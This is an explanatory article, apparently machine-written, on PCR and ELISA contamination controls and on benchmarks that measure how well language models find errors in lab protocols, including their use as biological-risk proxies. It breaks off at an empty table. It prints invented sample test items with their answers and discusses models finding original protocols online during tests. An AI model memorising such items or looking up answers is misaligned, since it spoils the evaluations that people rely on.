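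Pipettes can carry DNA between samples because drawing up liquid makes a fine mist, some of which rises into the barrel and falls into a later tube. The plug in a filter tip blocks this mist. A model could also easily carry over the cell culture habit of wiping the bench with ethanol. Ethanol kills many microbes but doesn't destroy DNA, so a bench wiped only with ethanol may still hold old PCR product. The laboratory in *Vaginal microbiome in women from Greenland assessed by microscopy and quantitative PCR* used hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), ultraviolet light, filter tips, separate rooms and separate staff.

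Laboratories can also guard against old PCR product chemically. In every PCR, they replace the building block for T with one for uracil (U), a base that DNA doesn't normally contain. Before the next PCR, an enzyme attacks any DNA that contains uracil, so Taq can no longer copy the old product, while the sample's own DNA survives. In the GFP example, this would have worked only if the laboratory had already used uracil the week before. *Research on the ecology of ticks and tick-borne pathogens* adds that the method is incompatible with proofreading polymerases, which correct their own copying mistakes. The enzyme may therefore have no effect, or stop the reaction, when a model adds it to a protocol as an extra safeguard.

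### Where the blanks go

A blank can detect contamination only from the steps it goes through. A no-template control is added when the PCR is set up, so it can't detect contamination from the extraction kit, which may contain bacterial DNA from the factory. An extraction blank goes through both extraction and PCR, so it can detect contamination from either. For *A novel method for extracting nucleic acids from dried blood spots*, researchers made every eighth sample a piece of blank filter paper, and cut, extracted and tested it with the rest. That comes to 12 blanks on a full 96-well plate, far more than most protocols call for, but the method had to detect very small amounts of DNA.

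The position of a blank on the plate also matters, because one in a far corner will probably stay clean even if samples in the middle splash into each other. Well spacing is among the criteria in PRISM, the test of PCR plans mentioned earlier. *Low-Cost 3D Printers Enable High-Quality and Automated Sample Preparation and Molecular Detection* tested a 3D printer converted into an extraction robot by placing wells with 10 million cells of a common soil bacterium directly beside wells with ten cells or none, and found no carry-over. Routine work calls for a compromise that keeps the strongest samples away from the weakest and puts a few blanks in between.

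Comparing blanks can also show where contamination comes from. In *Carryover Contamination-Controlled Amplicon Sequencing Workflow for Accurate Qualitative and Quantitative Detection*, researchers left open tubes of water in two PCR rooms for a day and then ran a sequencing test for the COVID-19 virus on them. About 0.36% and 0.32% of the DNA readings matched the target, compared with 0.31% for a tube left outdoors, far from the laboratory. The similar results make a source common to all the tubes, such as the reagents, more likely than the air in the rooms, although the researchers ran only one test for each place and length of time.

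### Protecting the worker and protecting the result

A protocol can have a thorough safety section and still do nothing to protect the result. A fume hood draws air away from the worker, but it pulls room air over the open dish, so it is a poor place for cell culture. Some clean benches do the reverse, blowing filtered air over the sample and towards the worker. The prompt that Sun and colleagues used to check their training data covers hazards, protective equipment, fume hoods and waste. A PCR protocol could meet all of these requirements without including a blank.

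*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can identify ordinary hazards to people, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. In the latest version, which covers 19 models, GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only questions, at 86.55%. The scenarios were harder when models had to list the hazards themselves. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored highest on that task, at 67.85%, partly because it wrote longer lists; GPT-4o overtook it when every model had to name the same number of hazards. Models did better at predicting what would go wrong, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring highest at 85.85%. On average, models covered 70.31% of the most common hazards but only 52.91% of the ways someone might carry out the work improperly. These models are now old, but none of the eight newer ones tested in *LabOPBench* (2026) scored above 51% on its experiment-safety items,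 though there were only 21.

Models may also be better at choosing the right control from a set of answers than at listing the controls an experiment needs. A model may answer correctly when asked whether qPCR needs a no-template control, but still leave it out of a protocol.

### Missing controls in generated protocols

Expert reviews haven't separately reported how often generated protocols omit blanks, filter tips or sterile handling, so the rates are unknown. Reviewers for *BioMARS 2.0* scored 376 protocols on five dimensions, none of them devoted to controls or contamination. The earlier *BioMARS* paper describes a generated procedure for changing culture medium that lost marks, but the only omissions it mentions are the temperature and the carbon dioxide level. Sivakumar and colleagues don't report how many of the missed points in the BenchBench-Protocol plan audits were controls.

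The clearest count comes from the BenchBench-Cloning task mentioned earlier, in which all 39 submissions lacked the same control. Ribosomes, the machines that read RNA three letters at a time to make protein, sometimes run past a stop signal. The scientist wants to know which reading frame they are in afterwards, meaning how they group the letters into threes. The design puts the gene for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that makes light, after the stop signal. Light is meant to show that a ribosome read through, but a ribosome that stopped and then started afresh further along would also produce light. The missing control is a construct with a second stop signal that closes the luciferase reading frame, which would let the scientist distinguish the two explanations.

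Several systems mentioned in their written answers that ribosomes might start afresh. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, the systems treated this as background shared by all the constructs instead of something to measure. They seem to have known about the alternative explanation but not seen that the experiment had to rule it out. It is striking that eight leading systems made the same omission, but it concerns one unusual control. The systems were also asked for the smallest possible set of constructs, which may have discouraged them from adding more. In a different task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol built eight constructs in every attempt when four would have been enough, so models don't always include too few.

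Models make similar mistakes when they run experiments as well as plan them. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gave models 52 problems from real laboratories and let them request experiments from a simulation based on the laboratories' records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on the tasks that needed experiments. In seven of those runs, the main error was accepting an explanation without testing it. In one case, a sugar measurement on oysters was about 30% too low because a 1 µl transfer delivered only about 70% of the sample. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested that transfer.

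People make such mistakes too. In another of the tasks, taken from a scientist's open notebook, a protein reading turned out to come from soap in the buffer, not from the cells. A blank of buffer alone would have shown that. Wan and Zhu also compared what Claude Opus 5.5 planned with what it did, and found that it still earned 62% of the available marks on decisions that its plan hadn't mentioned. A model may therefore add a missing control when it does the work itself, but a scientist working from a printed protocol won't have the model there to add it.

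Tests of whether models can find errors in protocols mostly don't cover missing controls. For one of these tests, Laurent and colleagues told experts to insert errors that would cause "an unambiguous negative result", which excludes errors that cause false positives. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes BioLP-bench as requiring a model to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore changes that don't affect the outcome. Deleting a no-template control doesn't make a PCR fail, so a model that pointed out the missing control could be marked wrong.

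## Testing error detection by multiple choice: LAB-Bench ProtocolQA and its successors

ProtocolQA tests whether language models can find the fault in a protocol after an experiment has failed. It belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests that Laurent and colleagues published in 2024, two years before LABBench2. Each question starts from a protocol in which the test makers have inserted an error or removed a detail. It then describes a disappointing result, such as a gel with no band, and asks which of several changes would fix the problem. The version that OpenAI uses has 108 questions.

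Laurent and colleagues later described the multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier. A program only has to check whether the model picked the right letter. But the format also shows the model the correct answer among a few wrong ones, which can make a question much easier.

### A PCR question and its options

The question below is invented. A protocol uses New England Biolabs' Taq to copy the yeast gene from earlier sections, which gives a product of 2,098 base pairs. In each of 30 cycles, the primers bind at 61 °C and the enzyme then copies the template at 68 °C for 10 seconds. (The test maker shortened this step from 2 minutes 10 seconds.) The gel shows no band for the gene. A positive control with a product of 150 base pairs, run in the same machine with the same reagents, gives a strong band.

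By the supplier's rule of one minute per thousand bases, the enzyme can copy about 170 bases in 10 seconds, which is enough for the control but far too few for the gene. The table shows two sets of options that a test maker might write.

| | Careless options | Better options |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower the 95 °C step to 75 °C | Lower the binding temperature to 56 °C |
| B | Lengthen the 68 °C step to 2 minutes 10 seconds, so that the enzyme can copy all 2,098 bases | Lengthen the 68 °C step to 2 minutes 10 seconds |
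| C | Leave out the magnesium | Double the amount of template |
| D | Run 10 cycles instead of 30 | Run 35 cycles instead of 30 |
| E | There isn't enough information | There isn't enough information |

Among the careless options, A, C and D would all make the reaction worse, so anyone who knows the basics of PCR can choose B without working out what went wrong. Someone who knows nothing about PCR might also choose B, because it is the longest option, gives a reason and repeats a number from the question.

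The better options are harder to tell apart, because a scientist might try any of the four changes when a band is missing, and only the success of the short control points to B. But even these options narrow the search from every line of the protocol to four settings, and B draws attention to the step with the odd time. The reader can also check whether each change would explain the result. Without the options, the reader has to notice unaided that the copying step is too short.

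Option E lets the test-taker decline to answer, so the test can report the share of correct answers both among all questions and among attempted questions. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right scores 48% on the first measure and 80% on the second. A scientist deciding whether to trust a particular answer would want the second figure.

A random guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right, but ruling out three raises the chance to 50%. Giving a model the options without the protocol is a simple way to measure how much the options reveal. If it scores well above 20%, the options contain clues. OpenAI's reports on ProtocolQA don't include this check, so it is unclear how much such clues raise the scores.

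### o1-preview and the human experts

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o got 57.4% of the 108 questions right. A near-final version of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, got 73.1%, and the final version got 81%. The card doesn't give a human score for comparison. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 blog post on OpenAI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the makers of LAB-Bench found that human experts with internet access scored about 79%. (The post's author worked for the organisation that funded the test.)

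A lead of two percentage points is about two questions out of 108. If a model could answer 80% of all possible questions of this kind, its score on a random set of 108 would usually fall between 72% and 88%. The two scores therefore show that o1-preview was in the same range as the experts, but they are too close to show whether it was better.

The model and the experts also worked under different conditions. For OpenAI's chart, each model answered every question 32 times and was scored on its most common answer. If a model chose between two options and picked the right one 60% of the time, its most common answer over 32 attempts would be right about 87% of the time. The experts presumably answered each question once, but they could search the internet. According to the blog post, OpenAI doesn't make clear whether o1-preview could.

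Later results don't settle how models compare with experts on ProtocolQA. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. An online summary of the paper reports that top performance on ProtocolQA more than doubled. It also lists three tests on which the best models beat the experts without using tools. ProtocolQA isn't one of them, although OpenAI had already reported a score of 81% on it in 2024. Voting may explain some of the disagreement.

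The scale of the chart in the same summary can make a small lead look larger. The chart divides the model's lead over the experts by the gap between the expert score and 100%. With 81% for the model and 79% for the experts, the result is 0.02 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.10, so a lead of two questions appears as a tenth of the way from expert performance to a perfect score.

The LLM Stats leaderboard for ProtocolQA has a single entry, 79.0% for xAI's later model Grok-4.1 Thinking. Scores may have levelled off at around 80%, though two models from different companies are weak evidence. If scores have levelled off, errors in the answer key could be one reason. According to the 2024 blog post, only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a popular test of graduate-level science, had uncontroversially correct answers. The share for ProtocolQA may be higher or lower.

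### The same questions without options

OpenAI also turned the 108 questions into a short-answer test. The test-taker still sees the faulty protocol and the failed result, but has to propose a fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025) reports scores for 19 scientists, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score, which presumably combines their answers, was 54%.

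Blind guessing explains little of the drop in expert scores from 79% to 42%. If the experts in the multiple-choice test knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest from five options, they would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, which equals 79% when *k* is about 74%. Guessing would then account for only about five of the 37 points. Much of the rest may come from ruling out poor options or recognising a fix that the expert would not have thought of. But the two scores came from different groups of experts, who may have had different amounts of time and help, so the options may not explain the whole gap.

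Grading can also lower scores in a free-answer test. In the PCR example, someone might write that the enzyme doesn't have enough time to copy the gene, without suggesting a new time. That answer identifies the fault but doesn't fully specify the fix, so the grader has to decide whether to accept it. In the multiple-choice version, someone with the same thought would pick B.

Every model in the GPT-5 card scored below the scientists' median. The best was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web. In 2024, o1-preview seemed to match experts at troubleshooting protocols, but a year later stronger models fell short of experts on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. An evaluator who had seen only one version of the test could have misjudged how models compared with people. Newer models may have overtaken the scientists since.

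### ProtocolQA2

By 2026, models had nearly reached the maximum score on several parts of LAB-Bench or had passed the human score. Laurent and colleagues therefore replaced it with LABBench2, whose protocol test, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions and no answer options. Its protocols are longer and more complicated than ProtocolQA's. In some questions, the model receives the protocol as a published document, such as a PDF, and must find the error in it.

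Experts took the protocols from Protocols.io and the methods sections of published papers, or supplied their own, some of them unpublished. They inserted an error, such as a different incubation temperature, and wrote a question based on the failure it would cause. The question asks for only one important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. In the PCR example, a model that proposed changing the binding temperature, the template, the number of cycles and the copying time would include the right fix without having diagnosed the problem. However, the rule also excludes a reasonable response, since a careful scientist might name two likely causes and suggest testing the cheaper one first.

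Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench across the types of task that both cover. This range covers all the shared task types, not just protocols, and it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the answer options and how much from harder material.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report scores on ProtocolQA2 itself in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*. Their own system, ProtoPilot, scored 63.2%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 62.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 59.0%, the latter two with access to tools. On 125 questions, ProtoPilot's score corresponds to 79 correct answers, one or two more than Gemini 3 Pro and about five more than Claude Opus 4.6. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the ranking could easily change with a different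 set.

Laurent and colleagues' paper doesn't independently confirm these figures. It presents the ProtocolQA2 results as charts, and its text discusses Claude Opus 4.5, not 4.6. The scores therefore depend on the report of a team that was comparing its own system with its rivals' systems. All three systems predate Claude Opus 5.

Taken at face value, the best of these systems, at 63%, missed more than a third of the errors, even though it was told that something was wrong and what the result was. That score is hard to judge because Laurent and colleagues don't report how people do on ProtocolQA2. If scientists found ProtocolQA2 as hard as the short-answer version of the first test, 63% would be well above their median.

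### Questions that models may have seen before

A model may have seen a public test question and its answer during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. The same is true of the newer test, LABBench2, because Laurent and colleagues have also put its questions online.

Training on the original protocol can help a model find an error even if the question itself was not in its training data. The New England Biolabs sheet is public, and the training data may include many protocols that repeat its timings. The model might then flag a 10-second copying step for a 2,098-base-pair product because it differs from those timings. That knowledge is useful, but it would help less with an unusual procedure that a scientist wrote last week.

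A model with web access can open the original protocol and compare it with the altered version. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the short-answer questions, it blocked a list of websites and removed them from the search results. It also ran software that flagged possible cheating, and people reviewed every flagged attempt. Laurent and colleagues gave models web search but don't describe any such precautions. Jiang and colleagues report that tools improved ProtocolQA2 scores in every model family. Some of that improvement may come from models finding the original protocol, and some from looking up facts, as a scientist would.

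One way to test for memorisation is to change a question so that the old answer becomes wrong. If the gene in the PCR example were only 150 base pairs long and the gel showed an unwanted band as well as the right one, the 10-second step would be long enough. A model that still recommended 2 minutes 10 seconds would be repeating a memorised answer. Neither OpenAI nor Laurent and colleagues estimate how many points memorisation adds to ProtocolQA scores.

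OpenAI tried to avoid the problem with another test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates in relevant fields wrote down protocols they had used that weren't available online. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each of the 52 protocols, 156 in all, and independent experts reviewed them. The errors are more realistic than those in ProtocolQA, and many depend on practical technique that written protocols often leave out.

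Twelve other experts took the test. OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold, roughly the score of the third-best expert. An average expert scored 42% on the short-answer ProtocolQA test, so TroubleshootingBench seems considerably harder, if the two groups were equally skilled. But the questions span several specialties, and experts may have done badly on protocols outside their own. Some failures may also have had more than one plausible cause, so a good answer could have lost marks.

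GPT-5 did best among the models, beating OpenAI's older o3 by one percentage point, or between one and two questions. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow, because they mainly reflect how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions. They don't fully account for the possibility that a different set of questions would have suited o3 better.

New questions are expensive to write and are useful only until they appear in training data. Keeping them private helps prevent this but makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key.

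### Advantages of fixed answers

The multiple-choice version still has advantages over the tests that followed it. Each answer is a letter that is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether it is close enough, and graders can't disagree as they did in BenchBench-Protocol.

The test is also easy to repeat. If Justen used the same 108 questions as OpenAI, running 27 models ten times each produced 29,160 answers to ProtocolQA alone, which a program could mark in seconds. No laboratory could run that many PCRs to check the answers, and few could afford to have scientists read them. Repetition also shows whether a model gives the same answer every time, which matters to someone who will ask it only once.

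Fixed questions let researchers compare models over time and with people. GPT-4o scored 57.4% and o1-preview scored 81%, a difference of about 25 questions, which is far more than chance would usually produce. Both models had the same answer options, including any clues in them. o1-preview may have been better at using those clues, but some of the improvement probably reflects better troubleshooting.

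### What a high score says about writing protocols

ProtocolQA most closely resembles troubleshooting a failed experiment, although it leaves out failures unrelated to the written protocol, such as a stale reagent. It is less like checking a new protocol before starting work, when there is no failed result to explain.

Knowing the result makes the error much easier to find. In the PCR question, a strong band for a short product and none for a long one points almost directly to the copying time. Without that result, the reader has to notice "10 seconds" among a dozen other times, temperatures and volumes that all look ordinary. ProtocolQA2 also leaves out errors that cause no obvious failure, such as a missing no-template control.

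The questions also make clear that the protocol contains an error. None of these tests, as described, includes unaltered protocols, so their scores don't measure false alarms. A model that proposed a change to every protocol could still score well, but it would be a nuisance in a laboratory, where it would also report faults in sound protocols.

A model's own protocol may contain several errors at once. Suppose the PCR protocol had the 10-second step and also used a buffer without magnesium. Correcting only the time would still give no band, and the scientist might discard a correct diagnosis because the fix didn't seem to work.

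The same models can score very differently on two tests of error detection. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the maker of BioLP-bench, a free-text test, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scored 53%. On BioLP-bench, they scored 7.1% and 17%. If a model's ProtocolQA score is a poor guide to its score on a similar test, it is probably a worse guide to how well the model writes protocols.

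A low score can also mislead. The post's author argues that a model that clearly failed the multiple-choice test probably couldn't give a beginner meaningful help in the laboratory. That is plausible for a test on which experts score 79%, but less so for the short-answer version, on which half of the experienced scientists scored 42% or less. Scientists with that much training routinely write protocols that work, because outside a test they can look things up, ask a colleague and do a trial run before relying on the result.

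## Testing error detection in free text: BioLP-bench

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. The test maker introduces one mistake that would make the protocol fail, along with some benign changes, and the model has to identify the mistake in its own words (xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, 2025). This is closer than ProtocolQA to how a scientist checks a new protocol, with no list of possible fixes to choose from and no failed result to work back from.

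According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's risk assessment of a coding model, another model grades the answers. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR, DNA sequencing and transfection (getting DNA into cultured cells). Meta doesn't give the number of questions, but its margins of error suggest about 750 to 800. For example, one model scored 25.0% with a margin of 3.1 percentage points, which is what about 750 separate questions would produce. That is around 70 questions per technique, so many are presumably versions of the same few protocols.

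### An ELISA with four changes

One of the 11 techniques is ELISA, which measures a protein by producing a colour. The invented example below measures leptin, a hormone. An antibody on the bottom of a plastic well catches the leptin, and a second antibody, which carries the vitamin biotin, binds to the leptin from above. Streptavidin, a protein that binds to biotin, then attaches an enzyme to the second antibody. The enzyme turns TMB, a colourless substance, blue. Acid then turns the blue to yellow, which a machine can measure and which is stronger when there is more leptin.

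| Step | Working protocol | Altered protocol | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coat the wells with the first antibody | Overnight at 4 °C | Overnight at 4 °C | – |
| 2. Block with albumin | 1% for 1 hour | 2% for 1 hour | None |
| 3. Add samples and leptin standards | 2 hours | 2 hours | – |
| 4. Wash, here and after steps 5 and 6 | 3 times | 4 times | None |
| 5. Add the second antibody, with biotin | 1 hour | 90 minutes | Almost none |
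| 6. Add streptavidin with an enzyme attached | Horseradish peroxidase | Alkaline phosphatase | No colour |
| 7. Add TMB | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | – |
| 8. Add acid and measure the colour | At 450 nm | At 450 nm | – |

Alkaline phosphatase doesn't act on TMB, so every well stays colourless, including the standards that contain a known amount of leptin. Step 6 is fine by itself, since many laboratories use alkaline phosphatase for ELISA with a different colour-forming substance. The reader can see the mistake only by comparing step 6 with step 7.

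The benign changes make it harder to answer from memory. If the enzyme were the only change, a model that had memorised the working protocol could find the mistake by comparing the two versions. With four changes, a model that made the same comparison but couldn't tell which change mattered would choose correctly only a quarter of the time. The benign changes also help identify models that treat anything slightly unusual as an error.

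A ProtocolQA question would also have included the failed result, in this example a plate with no colour even in the standards. Neither xAI nor Meta mentions a failed result when describing what a model receives in BioLP-bench.

### Which answers count as right

A free-text answer can be partly right. For example, someone might write that step 7 should use pNPP, which alkaline phosphatase turns yellow. This change could make the experiment work if the reader also replaced the acid, which would remove the yellow, and measured the colour at a different wavelength. But the test maker put the error in step 6.

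Descriptions of BioLP-bench differ on what the model must do, and whether that answer should count depends on which description is used. Sivakumar and colleagues write that the model has to identify the responsible step, which would rule the answer out. In its framework, xAI requires the model to identify the mistake, which the answer arguably does by noticing that the enzyme and the TMB don't match. xAI's later *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the task as finding and correcting mistakes. By that description, the answer would be incomplete, because it leaves the acid in place.

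The grader also needs a rule for answers that list several possible mistakes, a problem that ProtocolQA2 avoids by asking for only one.

Neither Meta nor xAI reports how often its grader agrees with a person. This omission matters most for low scores. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that finds 40% of the mistakes would score 39%, because the two kinds of grading error nearly cancel out. A model that finds only 5% would score about 9%, nearly double its true rate.

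### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The human participants found 38.4% of the mistakes, and o1-preview found 36%. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported 47% for the developer version of Grok 4 and 44% for the consumer app version. Later Grok models scored lower. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists 39.0% for a cheaper, faster model, and Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 37%.

Meta's May 2026 report has the lowest recent scores, but the three models it uses for comparison came out in 2025. None of the four models refused any BioLP-bench questions, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

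The table puts these results next to scores on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, where those are available.

| Reported | Test-taker | BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People (a different group for each test) | 38.4% | 79% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 36% | 81% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 17% | 53% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.1% | 48% |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 47% | 76% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 39.0% | – |
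| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 37% | 79% |
| May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | – |
| May 2026 | Code World Model | 17.7% | 53.1% |
| May 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% | – |
| May 2026 | Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% | – |

Grok 4.1 Thinking scored ten points lower than Grok 4 on BioLP-bench but three points higher on ProtocolQA. The three-point gain is only about three questions, so it could easily be chance. The ten-point drop is more than 70 questions, if xAI used the full set, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. A change in how xAI ran the test might have caused the drop. On a separate virology test, xAI reported 60% for Grok 4 in the November 2025 card and 55% for the same model in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

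The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, no longer includes BioLP-bench, and xAI doesn't explain why. It still includes multiple-choice ProtocolQA, on which Grok 4.20 scored 79%, the same as the human experts. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA among its biology tests, but not BioLP-bench. This makes it hard to tell how the strongest current models would do on BioLP-bench.

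### Similar on one test, far apart on the other

Ivanov was struck by how poorly the two tests agreed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only five points apart on ProtocolQA, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o found more than twice as many mistakes as Claude. He concluded that the tests might not measure what their makers think they do, and said nobody knew why the results differed.

One reply was that the results look consistent when compared with human scores. People and o1-preview were only about two points apart on each test, so BioLP-bench could be about twice as hard. Ivanov agreed about o1-preview but said he had been thinking of the other two models.

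The later scores mostly support the reply. Code World Model scored almost the same as GPT-4o on both tests. All the models in the table that scored around 50% on ProtocolQA found fewer than 20% of the mistakes on BioLP-bench, while those that scored around 80% found 36% to 47%. The two tests rank models in the same order when one is much better than another, but in different orders when the models are close together.

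Some of that disagreement probably arises because ProtocolQA has only about a hundred questions. With a sample that small, the true difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could plausibly be anywhere from an 8-point lead for Claude to an 18-point lead for GPT-4o. Scores also depend on how a team runs the test. OpenAI reported 57.4% for GPT-4o, four points more than Ivanov's figure. Meta tried six different opening instructions with Code World Model and got ProtocolQA scores from 48.6% to 53.1%. Each of these differences is nearly as large as the five-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude.

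But another pair of results in Meta's report is harder to explain by chance. Meta also used a private multiple-choice test of 400 questions about missing steps and the order of steps in protocols. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on it, 51.0% and 50.3%. On BioLP-bench, gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% and Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%, with margins of error of about three points or less. The private test isn't ProtocolQA and uses different protocols, but this is the same pattern that Ivanov described.

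### Possible causes

We need to explain why everyone scores so much lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA, and why models with equal scores on a multiple-choice test can have very different scores on BioLP-bench.

Removing the answer options probably caused most of the drop in human scores. The human score of 38.4% on BioLP-bench is close to those on OpenAI's two tests without options. The median was 42% on short-answer ProtocolQA, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an 80th percentile of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

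The participants' training is a less convincing explanation for the drop. Ivanov could only afford graduate students, and he doubted that they were comparable to the ProtocolQA experts, who had doctorates. But the scientists who took OpenAI's two tests also had doctorates, and they scored far below 79%. More experienced participants might have done somewhat better on BioLP-bench, but they probably wouldn't have doubled the score.

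Specialisation may matter more than a doctorate for finding mistakes. Few biologists regularly use all 11 techniques. Someone who found 70% of the mistakes in three familiar techniques and 27% in the other eight would average about 39%, close to the reported human score. A model that scored 47% on every technique would beat that person on average but do much worse on the three familiar ones.

The benign changes could lower scores, and they might also separate models that look equal on a multiple-choice test. In the ELISA example, a cautious model might flag the extra albumin or the fourth wash as a mistake. A multiple-choice question that didn't list either change as an answer wouldn't reveal this weakness. A tester could measure the effect by running the same protocols with only the fatal mistake and comparing the scores. Neither Meta nor xAI reports such a comparison.

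A strict grader would lower all the scores but wouldn't by itself create a twofold difference between models. If the grader rejected half the right answers, both models' scores would fall by half and the ratio between them would stay the same. A grader that accepted some wrong answers would bring the scores closer together. Grading could increase the ratio only if it treated the models differently, for example if one model tended to list several possible errors and the grader rejected lists.

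Mistakes in the answer key have a similarly limited effect. An answer in the key is wrong if a supposedly fatal change does no harm, if a supposedly benign one does, or if the original protocol already had a fault. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect checker could still score about 90%, so it would take an implausible number of wrong answers to reduce a skilled person's score to 38%. But a fault in one original protocol could affect dozens of questions, and a model that reported it would lose marks on all of them.

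Reusing the same protocols may also make Meta's margins of error too small, because its method resamples questions as if they were unrelated. If 70 questions are versions of one ELISA protocol, a model's strength on that protocol raises its score on many of them at once, and the score might change considerably on a new set of protocols.

Another possible cause is how long a model reasons before it answers. The mistake in the ELISA shows up in only one of the 28 pairs formed by its eight steps, and there are no answer options to narrow the search. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, and o1-preview, which reasons at length, scored about twice as high as GPT-4o. But Grok 4.1 Thinking also reasons before it answers, and it did worse than Grok 4, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

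### What developers conclude about biological risk

AI companies use BioLP-bench as one of their stand-ins for dangerous biological work, because a model that finds mistakes in ordinary protocols may be able to find them in dangerous ones too.

In its Grok 4 model card, xAI compared the model's score of 47% with the human score of 38.4%. Based on this comparison and the results of a virology test, it described the model's performance at finding such problems as "superhuman". xAI also announced filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological weapons, citing the model's strong biological capabilities in general.

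"Superhuman" is too strong a word for the BioLP-bench result. Grok 4 missed more than half of the mistakes, and the people it beat were graduate students. xAI doesn't say how many questions the students answered. If they answered 100 in total, the human score would have a margin of error of more than nine points, and Grok 4's 47% would fall just inside it. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI warns that human scores like these probably underestimate experts who know a particular field well.

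xAI doesn't treat the score as a measure of risk by itself. The Grok 4 card includes a caution that a high score shows greater capability to help with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk". The company's framework sets a condition for releasing a model, but it depends on a different test, made up of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. xAI planned to add thresholds for other tests, but as the framework stood in August 2025, no BioLP-bench score would have blocked a release.

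Meta compared Code World Model's BioLP-bench score with those of three models that anyone could already download, rather than with people's scores. The new model scored about the same as two of them and below the third, gpt-oss-120b, and the other biology tests gave similar results. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the existing risk.

This comparison avoids some of the problems with the human score, because it doesn't depend on whether graduate students were the right participants, and a strict grader affects all four models. It can show that one more model at the same level makes little difference, but not that the models already available are safe. If every developer reasoned this way, each release could raise the baseline for the next comparison.

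A low score also gives only limited reassurance about a particular model. The models in Meta's report answered the BioLP-bench questions without tools, whereas a real user could try several times, ask follow-up questions and let the model search for the original protocol. Meta also did not account for someone retraining the model for harmful purposes, which anyone can attempt with a downloadable model.

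A high score is weak evidence of danger for other reasons. Finding a mistake in a written protocol doesn't give anyone the materials, equipment or practical skill needed to carry it out. A test maker also chose the mistakes and inserted them. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' real requests to an AI system, distinguishes between tasks that come from laboratory practice and tasks "invented for measurement". BioLP-bench's tasks are of the second kind. A model might be good at spotting the wrong enzyme in an otherwise sound ELISA but poor at helping a beginner whose protocol has several faults and whose pipetting is unreliable.

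## Using a language model to check a protocol: what it finds, misses and wrongly flags

The protocols in ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench always contain an error, but a scientist who asks a chatbot to check a new protocol doesn't know whether it has one. A useful checker has to find errors, avoid flagging correct steps, and suggest repairs that work. Two papers from October 2026 test different parts of this. *LabCompiler* measures how well models name and repair an error, while Shao and colleagues measure how many errors a checker finds and how often it flags a correct step.

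### Naming an error and repairing it

LabCompiler, a system that turns written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots and the people working beside them, first checks and repairs each protocol. To test that stage, its developers inserted one error into each of 2,000 published protocols, mostly from public collections such as SciRecipe. They used four kinds of error, each in 500 protocols: deleting a step that a later one depends on, making an instruction vague, replacing a value or reagent with an unsuitable one, and making two steps contradict each other.

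The model has to identify the type of error and write a corrected protocol. Two model graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compare the correction with the reference protocol. A full repair gets 2 points, and a repair with a minor omission or inaccuracy gets 1. A correction gets 0 if the error remains or if it introduces a serious new one. The developers average the two grades and rescale the result to a 0–100 scale. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of errors whose type the model identified correctly, followed by the repair score.

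| Inserted error | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
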